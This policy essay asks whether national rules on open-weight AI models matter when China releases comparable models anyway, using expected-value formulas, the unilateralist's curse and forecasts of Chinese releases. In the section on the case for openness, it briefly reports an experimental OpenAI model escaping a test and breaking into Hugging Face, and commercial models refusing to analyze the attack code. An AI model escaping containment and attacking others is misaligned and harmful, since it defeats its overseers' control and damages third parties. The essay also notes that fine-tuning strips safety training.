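# Does national policy on open AI models matter if rival countries release theirs anyway?

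## Open models, rival countries and the claim that national policy is futile

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Governments have to decide how freely developers may publish their most capable models. A recurring argument is that a country's own policy on open models changes nothing and isn't worth debating, because other countries, today usually China, will publish powerful models anyway.

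Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a version of the argument in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). He argued that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from obtaining comparable ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a blunter version used by supporters of open models: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Stoica's version is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns only what malicious actors can obtain. It leaves open whether a restriction would change anything else, such as whose models businesses build on.

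### What publishing the weights allows

The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's app and adapt it to new uses (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its training data and code. Most frontier models called open source do not (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), so "open-weight" is the accurate word for them. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to reproduce the training, but much less to someone who only wants to use or alter the model.

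The clearest benefit of open models is private use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, send no data to the developer and pay only for computing, and the developer cannot later change the model or withdraw it. The British government's AI Security Institute lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 evaluation of hacking ability. Users can also modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance in a language that the developer neglected.

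Fine-tuning also removes safeguards. The owner of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, then adds input and output filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users. These added defenses disappear when somebody else runs the model, and the trained refusals don't last long either. Even training methods meant to resist tampering can be undone with a few dozen examples and some minutes of work, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But in the institute's joint experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering dangerous material out of the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defenses added after training.

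Hardware limits who can use the open models that rival countries release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for running that model, so many people who can download it would struggle to run it, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes.

A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but a release cannot be undone, because copies end up on machines the developer does not control. Taking down the download page only slows the spread. The argument that national policy is futile is therefore strongest for models China has already published, since no later decision by the US or Chinese government can recall them. For models that nobody has published yet, the argument depends on a forecast that rival countries will release them.

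### The cases for and against openness

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, argues that open models let companies and universities build on advanced AI without training their own model, paying a frontier developer for every task or depending on a single supplier. Outsiders can also inspect an open model for flaws, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that without open models, a handful of closed developers would hold too much power and bend regulation in their own favor. Supporters also say that open models help defenders against cyberattacks, and an incident in July 2026 supports this. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first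 tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to analyze the attack code. Its staff finished the work on their own systems with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is only one incident, however, and as Commey notes, nobody ran a controlled comparison.

The case against openness mostly concerns models with dangerous abilities. The developer of such a model cannot see who uses it, cut off abusers or fix copies already downloaded, and one person who strips the safeguards can pass the altered copy to everyone else. The companies behind the open letter concede that developers cannot control released weights, but answer that defenders need equally capable models. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic doubts that broad access necessarily favors defenders. Its example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and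 other defenses would take years to deploy. But it calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a particular ability helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may well differ between hacking and biology.

### Four national choices

A government has at least four decisions to make about open models, although people often speak of being for or against such models as though there were only one. A rival's release affects each decision differently.

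A government can restrict releases by its own developers. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 American bill, could effectively have prohibited American developers from publishing model weights. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, support for such measures grew after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The futility argument applies best to these restrictions. A restriction meant to keep a capability from people who might misuse it loses much of its purpose if they can download an equivalent model from China.

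The argument that rival countries will release their models anyway is no objection to banning the use of foreign open models, since without foreign releases there would be nothing to ban. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025 and that the Czech Republic did something similar for its state administration that July. In mid-2026 the Trump administration was considering a much wider ban. Critics of such bans call them futile for other reasons. Anthropic argues that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that research on the banned models "would simply continue without" American developers.

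A third policy is to subsidize open models at home because rival countries are releasing theirs. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises a set payment to any American developer whose open-weight model meets published standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes offering developers protection from antitrust law, instead of money, when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

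Finally, a government can require safety tests before any release, open or closed. Anthropic supports this for all sufficiently capable models and opposes a ban on open ones, which is consistent only if testing and a ban are treated as separate policies. Mandatory testing still restricts the release of models that fail, so part of the futility argument applies to it too. Anthropic accepts this, saying that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's participation, to be effective.

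### Why the rival is China

In this argument, a rival is a country whose releases supposedly make national policy pointless. It could be any country, but in the current market it is China. In Chatbot Arena's December 2025 rankings, which are based on users' comparisons of models' answers, Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In September 2026, Hedlin named four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Hall cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese open-weight models. American developers still release open-weight models too. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking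 Machines.

### Policy futility and advocacy futility

A futility objection holds that an action is pointless because the outcome will be the same without it. The everyday argument about China contains two. Policy futility is the claim that national policy would not change the outcome, because the rival acts anyway. Advocacy futility is the claim that advocacy would not change national policy. People switch between them, probably because both imply that there is no point in trying, but they depend on different evidence. Judging policy futility requires knowledge of Chinese developers and officials, and of what Chinese models can replace, while judging advocacy futility requires knowledge of legislators, lobbies and public opinion at home.

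*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that campaigning against open-weight models now would be futile, without claiming that national policy is powerless. Its author expects governments to ban these models after the first serious AI-assisted crime or attack, but thinks the coalition in favor of open weights is so strong that fighting it before any disaster would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". This reasoning does not depend on China's plans. Somebody who accepts it should still care which policy a government adopts, and a president or a large company might have good reason to act because they have more influence than a group of campaigners.

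The claim that national policy is futile goes further. If it is true, even an advocate who wins every vote would not change the outcome in question.

### Against restriction, and against worry

The claim is most familiar as an argument against restriction. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* bases it on a 2026 episode in which Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organizations. Within weeks, according to the institute, two security firms got comparable results by running several older open-weight models together. The institute concludes that a developer can control access to a particular model while the capability spreads by other routes. But it grants that limiting access may control who can use a capability easily, which is itself an effect. It also suggests that Beijing may restrict overseas access to China's best models,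 which would make American open models more important. That is a sensible point, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that rival countries will release their models whatever happens.

People also use this reasoning to ease concern about their own country's or company's releases, arguing that a new model adds no risk if equivalent models are already available. The formal version of this idea is marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

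In Commey's model, the claim that "ours adds nothing" is close to true for a group that would soon find an adequate substitute anyway. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year without the release, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the release would add *q* to what the group can do, releasing now raises the group's expected capability at that date by *q*·e^(−λt). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year the release adds on average about 39% of *q* for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For casual wrongdoers, who would hardly look for a substitute, λ is near zero and the release adds almost all of *q*. A free Chinese release would raise λ for all three groups, including casual wrongdoers. The futility argument therefore requires China to publish strong models, not just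 to be able to build them.

Marginal risk assessments can miss how risk accumulates across releases by many developers. Each release may add little risk to what is already available, then become part of the baseline for the next. The International AI Safety Report warns that these small increases can add up to a substantial one.

If Chinese releases make an American restriction useless against attackers, they also make many of the benefits of an American release redundant, since researchers and small firms can download the same Chinese models. The remaining benefits depend on a model's origin, such as freedom from Beijing's content rules. Those who fear American releases likewise have to ask how much danger an American release adds to what a Chinese one has already brought.

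Someone can accept that rival countries will release open models anyway and still see a role for national policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable, and concludes that societies should build resilience to the risks and that countries share an interest in managing them.

### Questions that test the claim

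It helps to fix one term first. A comparable release is an open-weight release by the rival that is good enough, and early enough, to serve most of the same uses. A model that arrives two years late, or that few people can run, may not qualify. To test the claim, a reader then has to answer these questions:

1. Which outcome is supposed to stay the same: what attackers can do, what defenders can do, or whose models the world uses?
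2. How likely is the rival to make a comparable release in the period that matters? The Chinese government has not settled how to balance openness against control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*
3. Does that likelihood depend on what one's own country does?
4. What would national policy change even if the comparable release came?
5. Can advocacy shift the policy, and at what cost to other causes?
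6. If the chance of making a difference is small, is the difference large enough to justify the effort?

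## The argument step by step and the reply from uncertainty

People who call a national policy on open models futile rarely spell out their reasoning. Applied to a restriction on releases by a country's own developers, it has four premises:

1. The rival will certainly make a comparable release.
2. Nothing the country does affects whether the rival will do so.
3. The rival's release alone produces the whole outcome that the restriction is meant to prevent.
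4. Nothing else about the restriction matters.

Therefore the restriction is irrelevant, and so is advocacy for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the country restricts its developers, the rival still publishes its model and criminals, for example, get a powerful hacking tool. The same happens if the country leaves its developers free. Since the two policies don't differ in any other way that matters, an advocate who persuades the government to switch from one to the other achieves nothing. Anyone who still thinks the policy matters must reject at least one premise.

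### What the replies deny

An early version of the argument was about the pace of AI research, not open models. In 2023 a Microsoft executive told Vox that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". Robert Wright quotes the remark in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*. He calls this the "Because China" argument and rejects it on two grounds. The first is that China was itself cautious, with AI rules stricter than any the United States or Europe was considering. The second is that "'Because China' is also an argument for pausing and reflecting", since America would have lost the contest if AI threw its society into chaos while China stayed stable.

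Neither objection applies well to open models. Chinese developers have published many strong models since 2023, so that year's strict rules evidently did not stop them. Wright's picture of a chaotic America beside a stable China also holds only if American policy decides which AI systems Americans are exposed to. That is plausible for products that American companies launch at home, but anyone in America can download a Chinese open-weight model.

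A narrower doubt is whether a rival would release its most dangerous models. Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls Beijing "a poor candidate for deliberately unleashing a catastrophic AI pathogen it cannot contain", because the Party's survival would be at stake. This seems right about deliberate releases, but a developer could publish a model without recognizing what it can do, and officials might not notice in time.

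Other replies deny that the rival is beyond influence. They oppose the view, published in Just Security in 2024, that China intends to win in open-source AI regardless of "the policies pursued by the United States and its allies". Anthropic thinks American policy can affect what China is able to build. It wants to keep powerful chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In its view, China cannot surpass American models without American chips, but distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of those models despite the chip shortage. A later Just Security article points out that Chinese firms kept releasing better models despite export restrictions. However, Anthropic's case depends on how those models compare with what the firms would have built without the restrictions, which nobody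 can observe.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes more direct leverage. The United States would allow a model into its market only if it complied with US safety rules, whether the model was open or closed, foreign or domestic. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate on testing.

MacCarthy also answers the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on published models would stop only legitimate users, since "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that gun bans do good even though outlaws can still get some guns. A ban on dangerous models could apply to the platforms that host the weights and the cloud companies whose machines run them. The comparison with guns is weak, because copying a file costs almost nothing. The point about hosting is stronger, since few people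 own the hardware for the largest models. But restricting hosts helps only against users who depend on companies within reach of American law, and MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem.

The futility argument also requires the rival's model to match the domestic one in the ability that people are worried about, because otherwise the rival's release would not produce the whole outcome. A Chinese model could match an American one on general tests and still be much worse at biology. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* judges each release by its marginal risk, which could be large for a model with a new dangerous capability, such as designing biological weapons.

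Advocates of openness usually argue that restrictions matter in other ways. The open letter that NVIDIA and many other technology companies signed warns against premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The 2024 article in Just Security says that China will compete whatever America does, but it also calls limits on American open models disastrous for national security. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain open models, but expects restriction to drive users toward unmonitored tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. These claims that restriction does harm may be true, but they contradict the claim that it does nothing.

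People who say that regulation would lose the AI race run together the same two claims, that rules are harmful and that they are futile. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," said Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, in an interview quoted in Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*. Schmidt's complaint was that rules would slow everybody down, which makes them harmful rather than futile. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three assumptions behind such reasoning: that deregulating produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers badly, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. All three presuppose that national policy has large effects. Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen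 months. This evidence also supports the futility objection, because a rival that catches up so fast can soon match whatever American developers withhold.

### What a restriction is worth

The premises are easier to test when expressed as numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the rival makes a comparable release if the country does not restrict its own developers. Influence, *i*, is how much the restriction lowers that probability, to *p* − *i*. If *i* is negative, the restriction makes the rival's release more likely. The letters in the table stand for how good each of the four possible outcomes is, all things considered.

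| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country restricts | W | X |
| Country does not restrict | Y | Z |

The residual effect, *d* = W − Y, is what the restriction changes even if the rival releases. The pivotal effect, *D* = X − Z, is what it changes if the rival holds back. The gain from the rival holding back when the country has restricted is *G* = X − W.

Without the restriction, the expected value is *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z. With it, the expected value is (*p* − *i*)W + (1 − *p* + *i*)X. Subtracting the former from the latter and grouping the terms gives:

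**value of restricting = *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*D* + *i*·*G***

If the rival is certain to release, *p* is 1 and the term with *D* disappears. If the country has no influence, *i* is 0 and the term with *G* disappears too. The remaining term, *d*, is zero if the rival's release produces the whole outcome and nothing else about the policy matters. The restriction is then worth nothing, however large *D* and *G* are.

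Both *D* and *d* are net effects that include the downsides of restricting as well as the harm it prevents, so either can be negative. Someone who believes open models do more good than harm can use the same formula with a negative *D*.

### The reply from uncertainty

The usual reply to the argument is that nobody knows what China will do. If *D* is 100 in arbitrary units, *p* is 0.9, and *d* and *i* are zero, the restriction is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, because there is still a one-in-ten chance that national policy decides the whole outcome. The restriction would be worth zero only if *p* were 1, which would require complete certainty about what a foreign government and several competing companies will do, and no forecast can justify that.

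The reply is sound but incomplete, because "nobody knows" is not a probability. The restriction is worth 1 if *p* is 0.99, but only 0.1 if *p* is 0.999. Showing that the policy is worth pursuing, and not merely that its value differs from zero, requires a forecast of *p*.

The reply also depends on *d* being close to zero. A restriction may burden researchers and small companies even when China's release has made it useless against criminals, and that burden makes *d* negative. If *p* is 0.9, a *d* of about −11 cancels the entire benefit. So a person who is only 90% sure that China will release its models can reasonably oppose the restriction if its net harm when China releases is more than a ninth of its benefit when China holds back.

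Uncertainty can also count against the restriction. If *D* is −100, because American open models would do a great deal of good in a world without Chinese ones, the same 10% chance makes the restriction worth −10.

### Other possible releasers

A more damaging objection is that countries other than China could also publish a comparable model. Mistral is French, and the Falcon models come from the United Arab Emirates. If some third party would release one whenever China did not, an American restriction would never determine whether such a model was available, so it would be worth nothing even though China's own conduct was uncertain.

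Third parties can do most of this damage even if each is less certain to release a model. Suppose five of them decide independently, each with a 30% chance of making a comparable release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The restriction matters only if China and the other five all hold back, so its value falls from 10 to about 1.7. The futility argument is therefore stronger when its first premise covers everyone outside the country's control. In this example, the probability that somebody releases is 98%, compared with 90% for China alone.

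This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five choose independently. If they always made the same choice, all of them would hold back 70% of the time and the restriction would be worth 7. Something close to this could happen after an accident that frightened every government at once. Competition has the opposite effect, since a developer may publish because nobody else has, in order to win users.

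A third party must also be able to train such a model. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025, China had about 15%, and everyone else had roughly a tenth. Five independent foreign developers with a 30% chance each is probably too many for the most capable models, but may be too few for smaller ones.

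### The unilateralist's curse

Someone can be likely to release a model even when most of those who could release it think that doing so would be harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one of several agents can act in a way that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgment. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for all of them.

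In the model, *N* agents, none of them selfish or biased toward acting, each estimate the true value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, each agent has some probability *r* of wrongly judging it beneficial, so the probability that at least one agent takes the step is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it rises to about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

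Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern, because one release is enough and nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues describe an older case from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and printed it.

The curse supports the forecast that somebody will release, but it also gives each country a reason for restraint. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an agent estimate what a step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since only then does the agent's own decision matter. In a version where the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Under their more general "principle of conformity", agents should become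 less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's excess of harmful steps. They could do this by discussing the evidence together or by deferring to one another.

This bears directly on *D*. With *d* and *i* at zero, an American restriction matters only if China and everyone else hold back. If they do so because they judge such a model too dangerous, their judgment is evidence about the danger, and the American government should raise its estimate of what a restriction would achieve. The government learns nothing about the danger if they hold back because they want to sell access.

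The model leaves out profit and military advantage, which surely influence real releases. It also cannot show that open models are harmful, because it assumes that the step is harmful. When a step is beneficial, having many agents who can take it helps, because one overcautious agent cannot block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that disputes the paper, remarks that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

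An agent may act because its forecast about a rival is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

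### Being unsure of the rival and being able to affect it

The claim that we are unsure what China will do is about *p*, the claim that we can affect what it does is about *i*, and neither implies the other. If *p* is 0.5 and *i* is zero, the restriction in the running example is worth 50, even though it has no effect on China's decision. Now suppose that China is certain to release unless America restricts, and that a restriction would lower the probability to 70%. With *G* at 100, the restriction is worth 30, even though we are certain what China will do if American policy stays as it is.

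The two claims also need different evidence. The Microsoft executive denied that an American slowdown would cause a Chinese one, but China could still slow down for its own reasons, as Wright expected. If Beijing closed its models, that would refute the forecast, but it wouldn't show that American policy had influenced the decision.

Other policies can also change *p*. Chip controls would not give a restriction on open releases any influence over China, but if they lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, they would raise the value of the restriction from 10 to 30. A policy that looks nearly futile alone may therefore be worth having in combination with others.

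Influence can also be negative. Chinese developers might respond to an American restriction by publishing a model they would otherwise have kept closed, hoping to win users. If *p* is 0.9 and the restriction makes China's release certain, *i* is −0.1. With *D* and *G* both at 100, the loss of 10 cancels the gain of 10 from the reply from uncertainty.

### Older arguments of the same kind

The economist Albert Hirschman studied such objections in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book about the arguments opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. In a passage reproduced in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, he defines the futility thesis as the claim that attempts at social change "will simply fail to 'make a dent.'" The perversity thesis holds that a reform worsens the condition it was meant to cure, and the jeopardy thesis that it endangers some earlier achievement. Opponents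 of restricting open models make all three arguments, saying that restriction would be useless against criminals, weaken American security and damage a tradition of open software that took decades to build. The perversity and futility theses can't both be true of the same outcome, because a policy that backfires has negative value rather than none.

Hirschman found a progressive counterpart to the futility thesis in the claim that a reform deserves support because history is moving its way. People make this kind of argument when they say governments should back open models because open models are bound to prevail. In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman wrote that such claims appeal to anxiety and fear. But he also told reformers to take the standard objections seriously, because their adversaries are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. So recognizing the futility thesis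 in a speech about China is not enough to refute it.

Philosophers discuss the same reasoning in debates about what individuals should do about climate change and eating meat. *Indeterminacy and impotence* (Hale 2022) divides claims that an action cannot bring about its intended outcome into three kinds. One kind, the inefficacy argument, holds that the action's effect is too small to matter, as with one Sunday drive and the climate. It would be odd to say this of American AI policy, though someone might well say it of a single letter to a legislator. Defenders of small actions usually appeal to expected value, or to the possibility that one more contribution crosses a threshold.

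An overdetermination argument holds that other people's actions already guarantee the outcome. When five marksmen fire at one victim, any one of them could have held fire without saving the victim's life. The claim that China will release its models anyway is an argument of this kind. Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. Hale reports that Martin Bunzl found no authentic ones, while Jonathan Schaffer sees them everywhere. For open models, the argument's strength depends largely on how closely the Chinese release matches the American one. If the Chinese release comes eight months later, it does not determine what happens in those eight months.

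The marksmen example also shows the problem with considering each country separately. If America and China each publish a dangerous model because the other will, each may be right that holding back alone would achieve nothing, even though they would have prevented the harm if both had held back.

In Hale's remaining kind, indeterminacy, the action affects the outcome, but the agent can neither predict nor control how other people respond. Hale gives the example of moving a saltshaker to the table against his wife's wishes. She may put it back, hide it in his dresser or replace the salt with sugar. Similarly, an American restriction could lead Chinese developers to hold back, fill the gap or carry on as before, so even the sign of *i* is unclear. Hale considers this problem harder than the other two, but he has in mind markets with millions of participants. He grants that small groups can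 coordinate by talking to one another, and only a small group of countries can train the most capable models.

Arms exporters use an overdetermination argument too. In 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if Britain closed its defense industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* replies that whoever does a bad thing is responsible for it, even if someone else would otherwise have done it. By this reasoning, a policy on open models matters for who causes harm as well as for whether harm occurs. The essay also claims that a consequentialist should judge an act with bad consequences wrong whatever others would have done. Most consequentialists would disagree, because they compare an act with its alternatives. The point about responsibility does not depend on that claim,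 and a government that accepts the point has a reason to restrict dangerous releases even if China is certain to make its own.

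## Forecasting whether China will keep releasing its strongest models

The value of a restriction depends heavily on *p*, the probability that China makes a comparable release. The claim that "China will release its models anyway" includes no estimate of *p*, and nobody could check it afterward because it doesn't specify which models or by when. Some Chinese company will almost certainly publish some model next year, but it is harder to predict whether one will publish a model strong enough to make an American restriction pointless. A forecast of that needs a capability level, a date and a rule for what counts as comparable.

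The capability level in a forecast can be fixed, such as the ability of one existing model, or moving, such as the ability of the best closed American model of the day. A fixed level gets easier to reach over time, but a moving level may not. People who fear that criminals will get a particular hacking tool should forecast a fixed level, while people who care about which country leads the market need a moving one.

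A forecast should date a model's release from the day its weights are published, because Chinese companies often launch a model before then. The start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later.

Whether a model counts as comparable depends partly on its license. According to ITHome's *Zhipu open-sources the GLM-5.3 model weights* (2026), businesses may use and fine-tune GLM-5.3, but an organization with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service. The same release might therefore be comparable for criminals, who would ignore that condition, but not for large American cloud companies, which could not.

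A question that meets these requirements might read: "Between 1 July and 31 December 2027, will a Chinese developer release a new model at least as capable as Kimi K3, with weights that people abroad can download and modify without asking permission?" The answer will be yes or no, though people may disagree about how to measure capability.

"China" also refers to several decision-makers. The answer is yes only if a Chinese company has such a model, the government allows its publication, and a company with permission wants to publish it. So *p* is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones are met. A forecaster should focus more on Beijing than on any one company's plans, because the government could block every release, while a release needs only one willing company.

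### The record from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3

In January 2025, the start-up DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its success changed minds at other Chinese companies about publishing their models. Zhipu had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, a director there, later said its leaders had learned from R1 that publishing a model could make them famous and still bring in business. Li also said Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software use a model running on the owner's machines. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote these remarks in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation.

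Other companies were less committed to open release. ByteDance kept its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but sold access to Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who put more weight on API revenue. Later that year the company also kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed.

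Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks business reasons best explain that choice. He writes in Tech Policy Press that Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has the machines to serve users itself and hopes to sell them other services. With Qwen 3.8, the company resumed publishing the weights of its Max models and sought a share of the revenue when other firms run them. The closing of Qwen 3.6 was not the start of a government crackdown.

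On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang note that officials at the meetings also raised treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and covered foreign access to both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not yet decided anything.

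Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some observers concluded from one line, "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", that China had committed to open models, but Webster disagrees. Xi presented four views on AI, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He also closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. The speech is weak evidence for any forecast because officials could cite it to support a ban or continued releases.

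Moonshot's conduct is better evidence. It uploaded Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, less than three weeks after the Reuters report and a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference. They had reasons to say this even if it was untrue, and Asia Society suspects that the consensus in favor of open weights is less durable than the laboratories believe.

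Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights at launch because the model was better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the developer's own test results. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above the closed American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it remained behind both at exploiting what it found. Zhipu missed its announced publication date for the weights, spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation and released them on 28 August.

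Zhipu says it made this decision itself. The episode shows that a Chinese company may hold back a model because of what the model can do, but Zhipu published this one after a two-week delay. An American restriction that kept a similar capability from criminals only until that release would have gained very little time.

### Why Beijing has let the releases continue

Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It did not stop the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently thought the risks acceptable. Open releases also bring considerable benefits, putting Chinese technology into products around the world and helping start-ups attract money and staff. They also undercut the expensive services of American companies, which may please Chinese officials while the United States restricts China's access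 to chips.

Cheung and Wang add several reasons why releasing models openly serves China's national interests. China has far less computing power than the United States, and publishing a model lets developers elsewhere help improve it. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Government offices, banks and the military can run such a model offline on secret data, without fear that a supplier will cut them off.

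Not all of these reasons support releases abroad. The government could license the weights to domestic banks and chipmakers and forbid exporting them. Getting help from foreign developers and influence over foreign countries requires release abroad, and Beijing has recently staked more on that influence. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of its new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aim is to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang think it mainly provides access to Chinese models. Closing the best models soon afterward would take away much of what those countries joined for.

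Webster then considers which risks could outweigh these benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would be enough, because the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, and the authorities already monitor the platforms a dissident would need to reach people.

He takes hacking more seriously. If criminals used a Chinese model in a catastrophic attack, China might be blamed as it was over Covid. But Chinese systems were already vulnerable to foreign states, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. It is hard to say which capability would make officials feel much less safe. An engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang: few people have the hardware to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, also has stronger models of its own. This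 argument is more reassuring about Kimi K3 than about GLM-5.3, which needs much less hardware.

A laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen might also frighten China's leaders into new controls. Even then, Webster points out, officials could order companies to filter the training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases. They might consider those measures sufficient even if foreign experts did not.

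Finally, Chinese officials may expect some warning of new dangers. The best Chinese models trail the American ones, so new dangers should show up in America first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or demand a fix. GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on this, because Zhipu wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. A company that is behind overall can still be surprised by its own model. But Zhipu noticed before publishing the model, as officials would be counting on companies to do.

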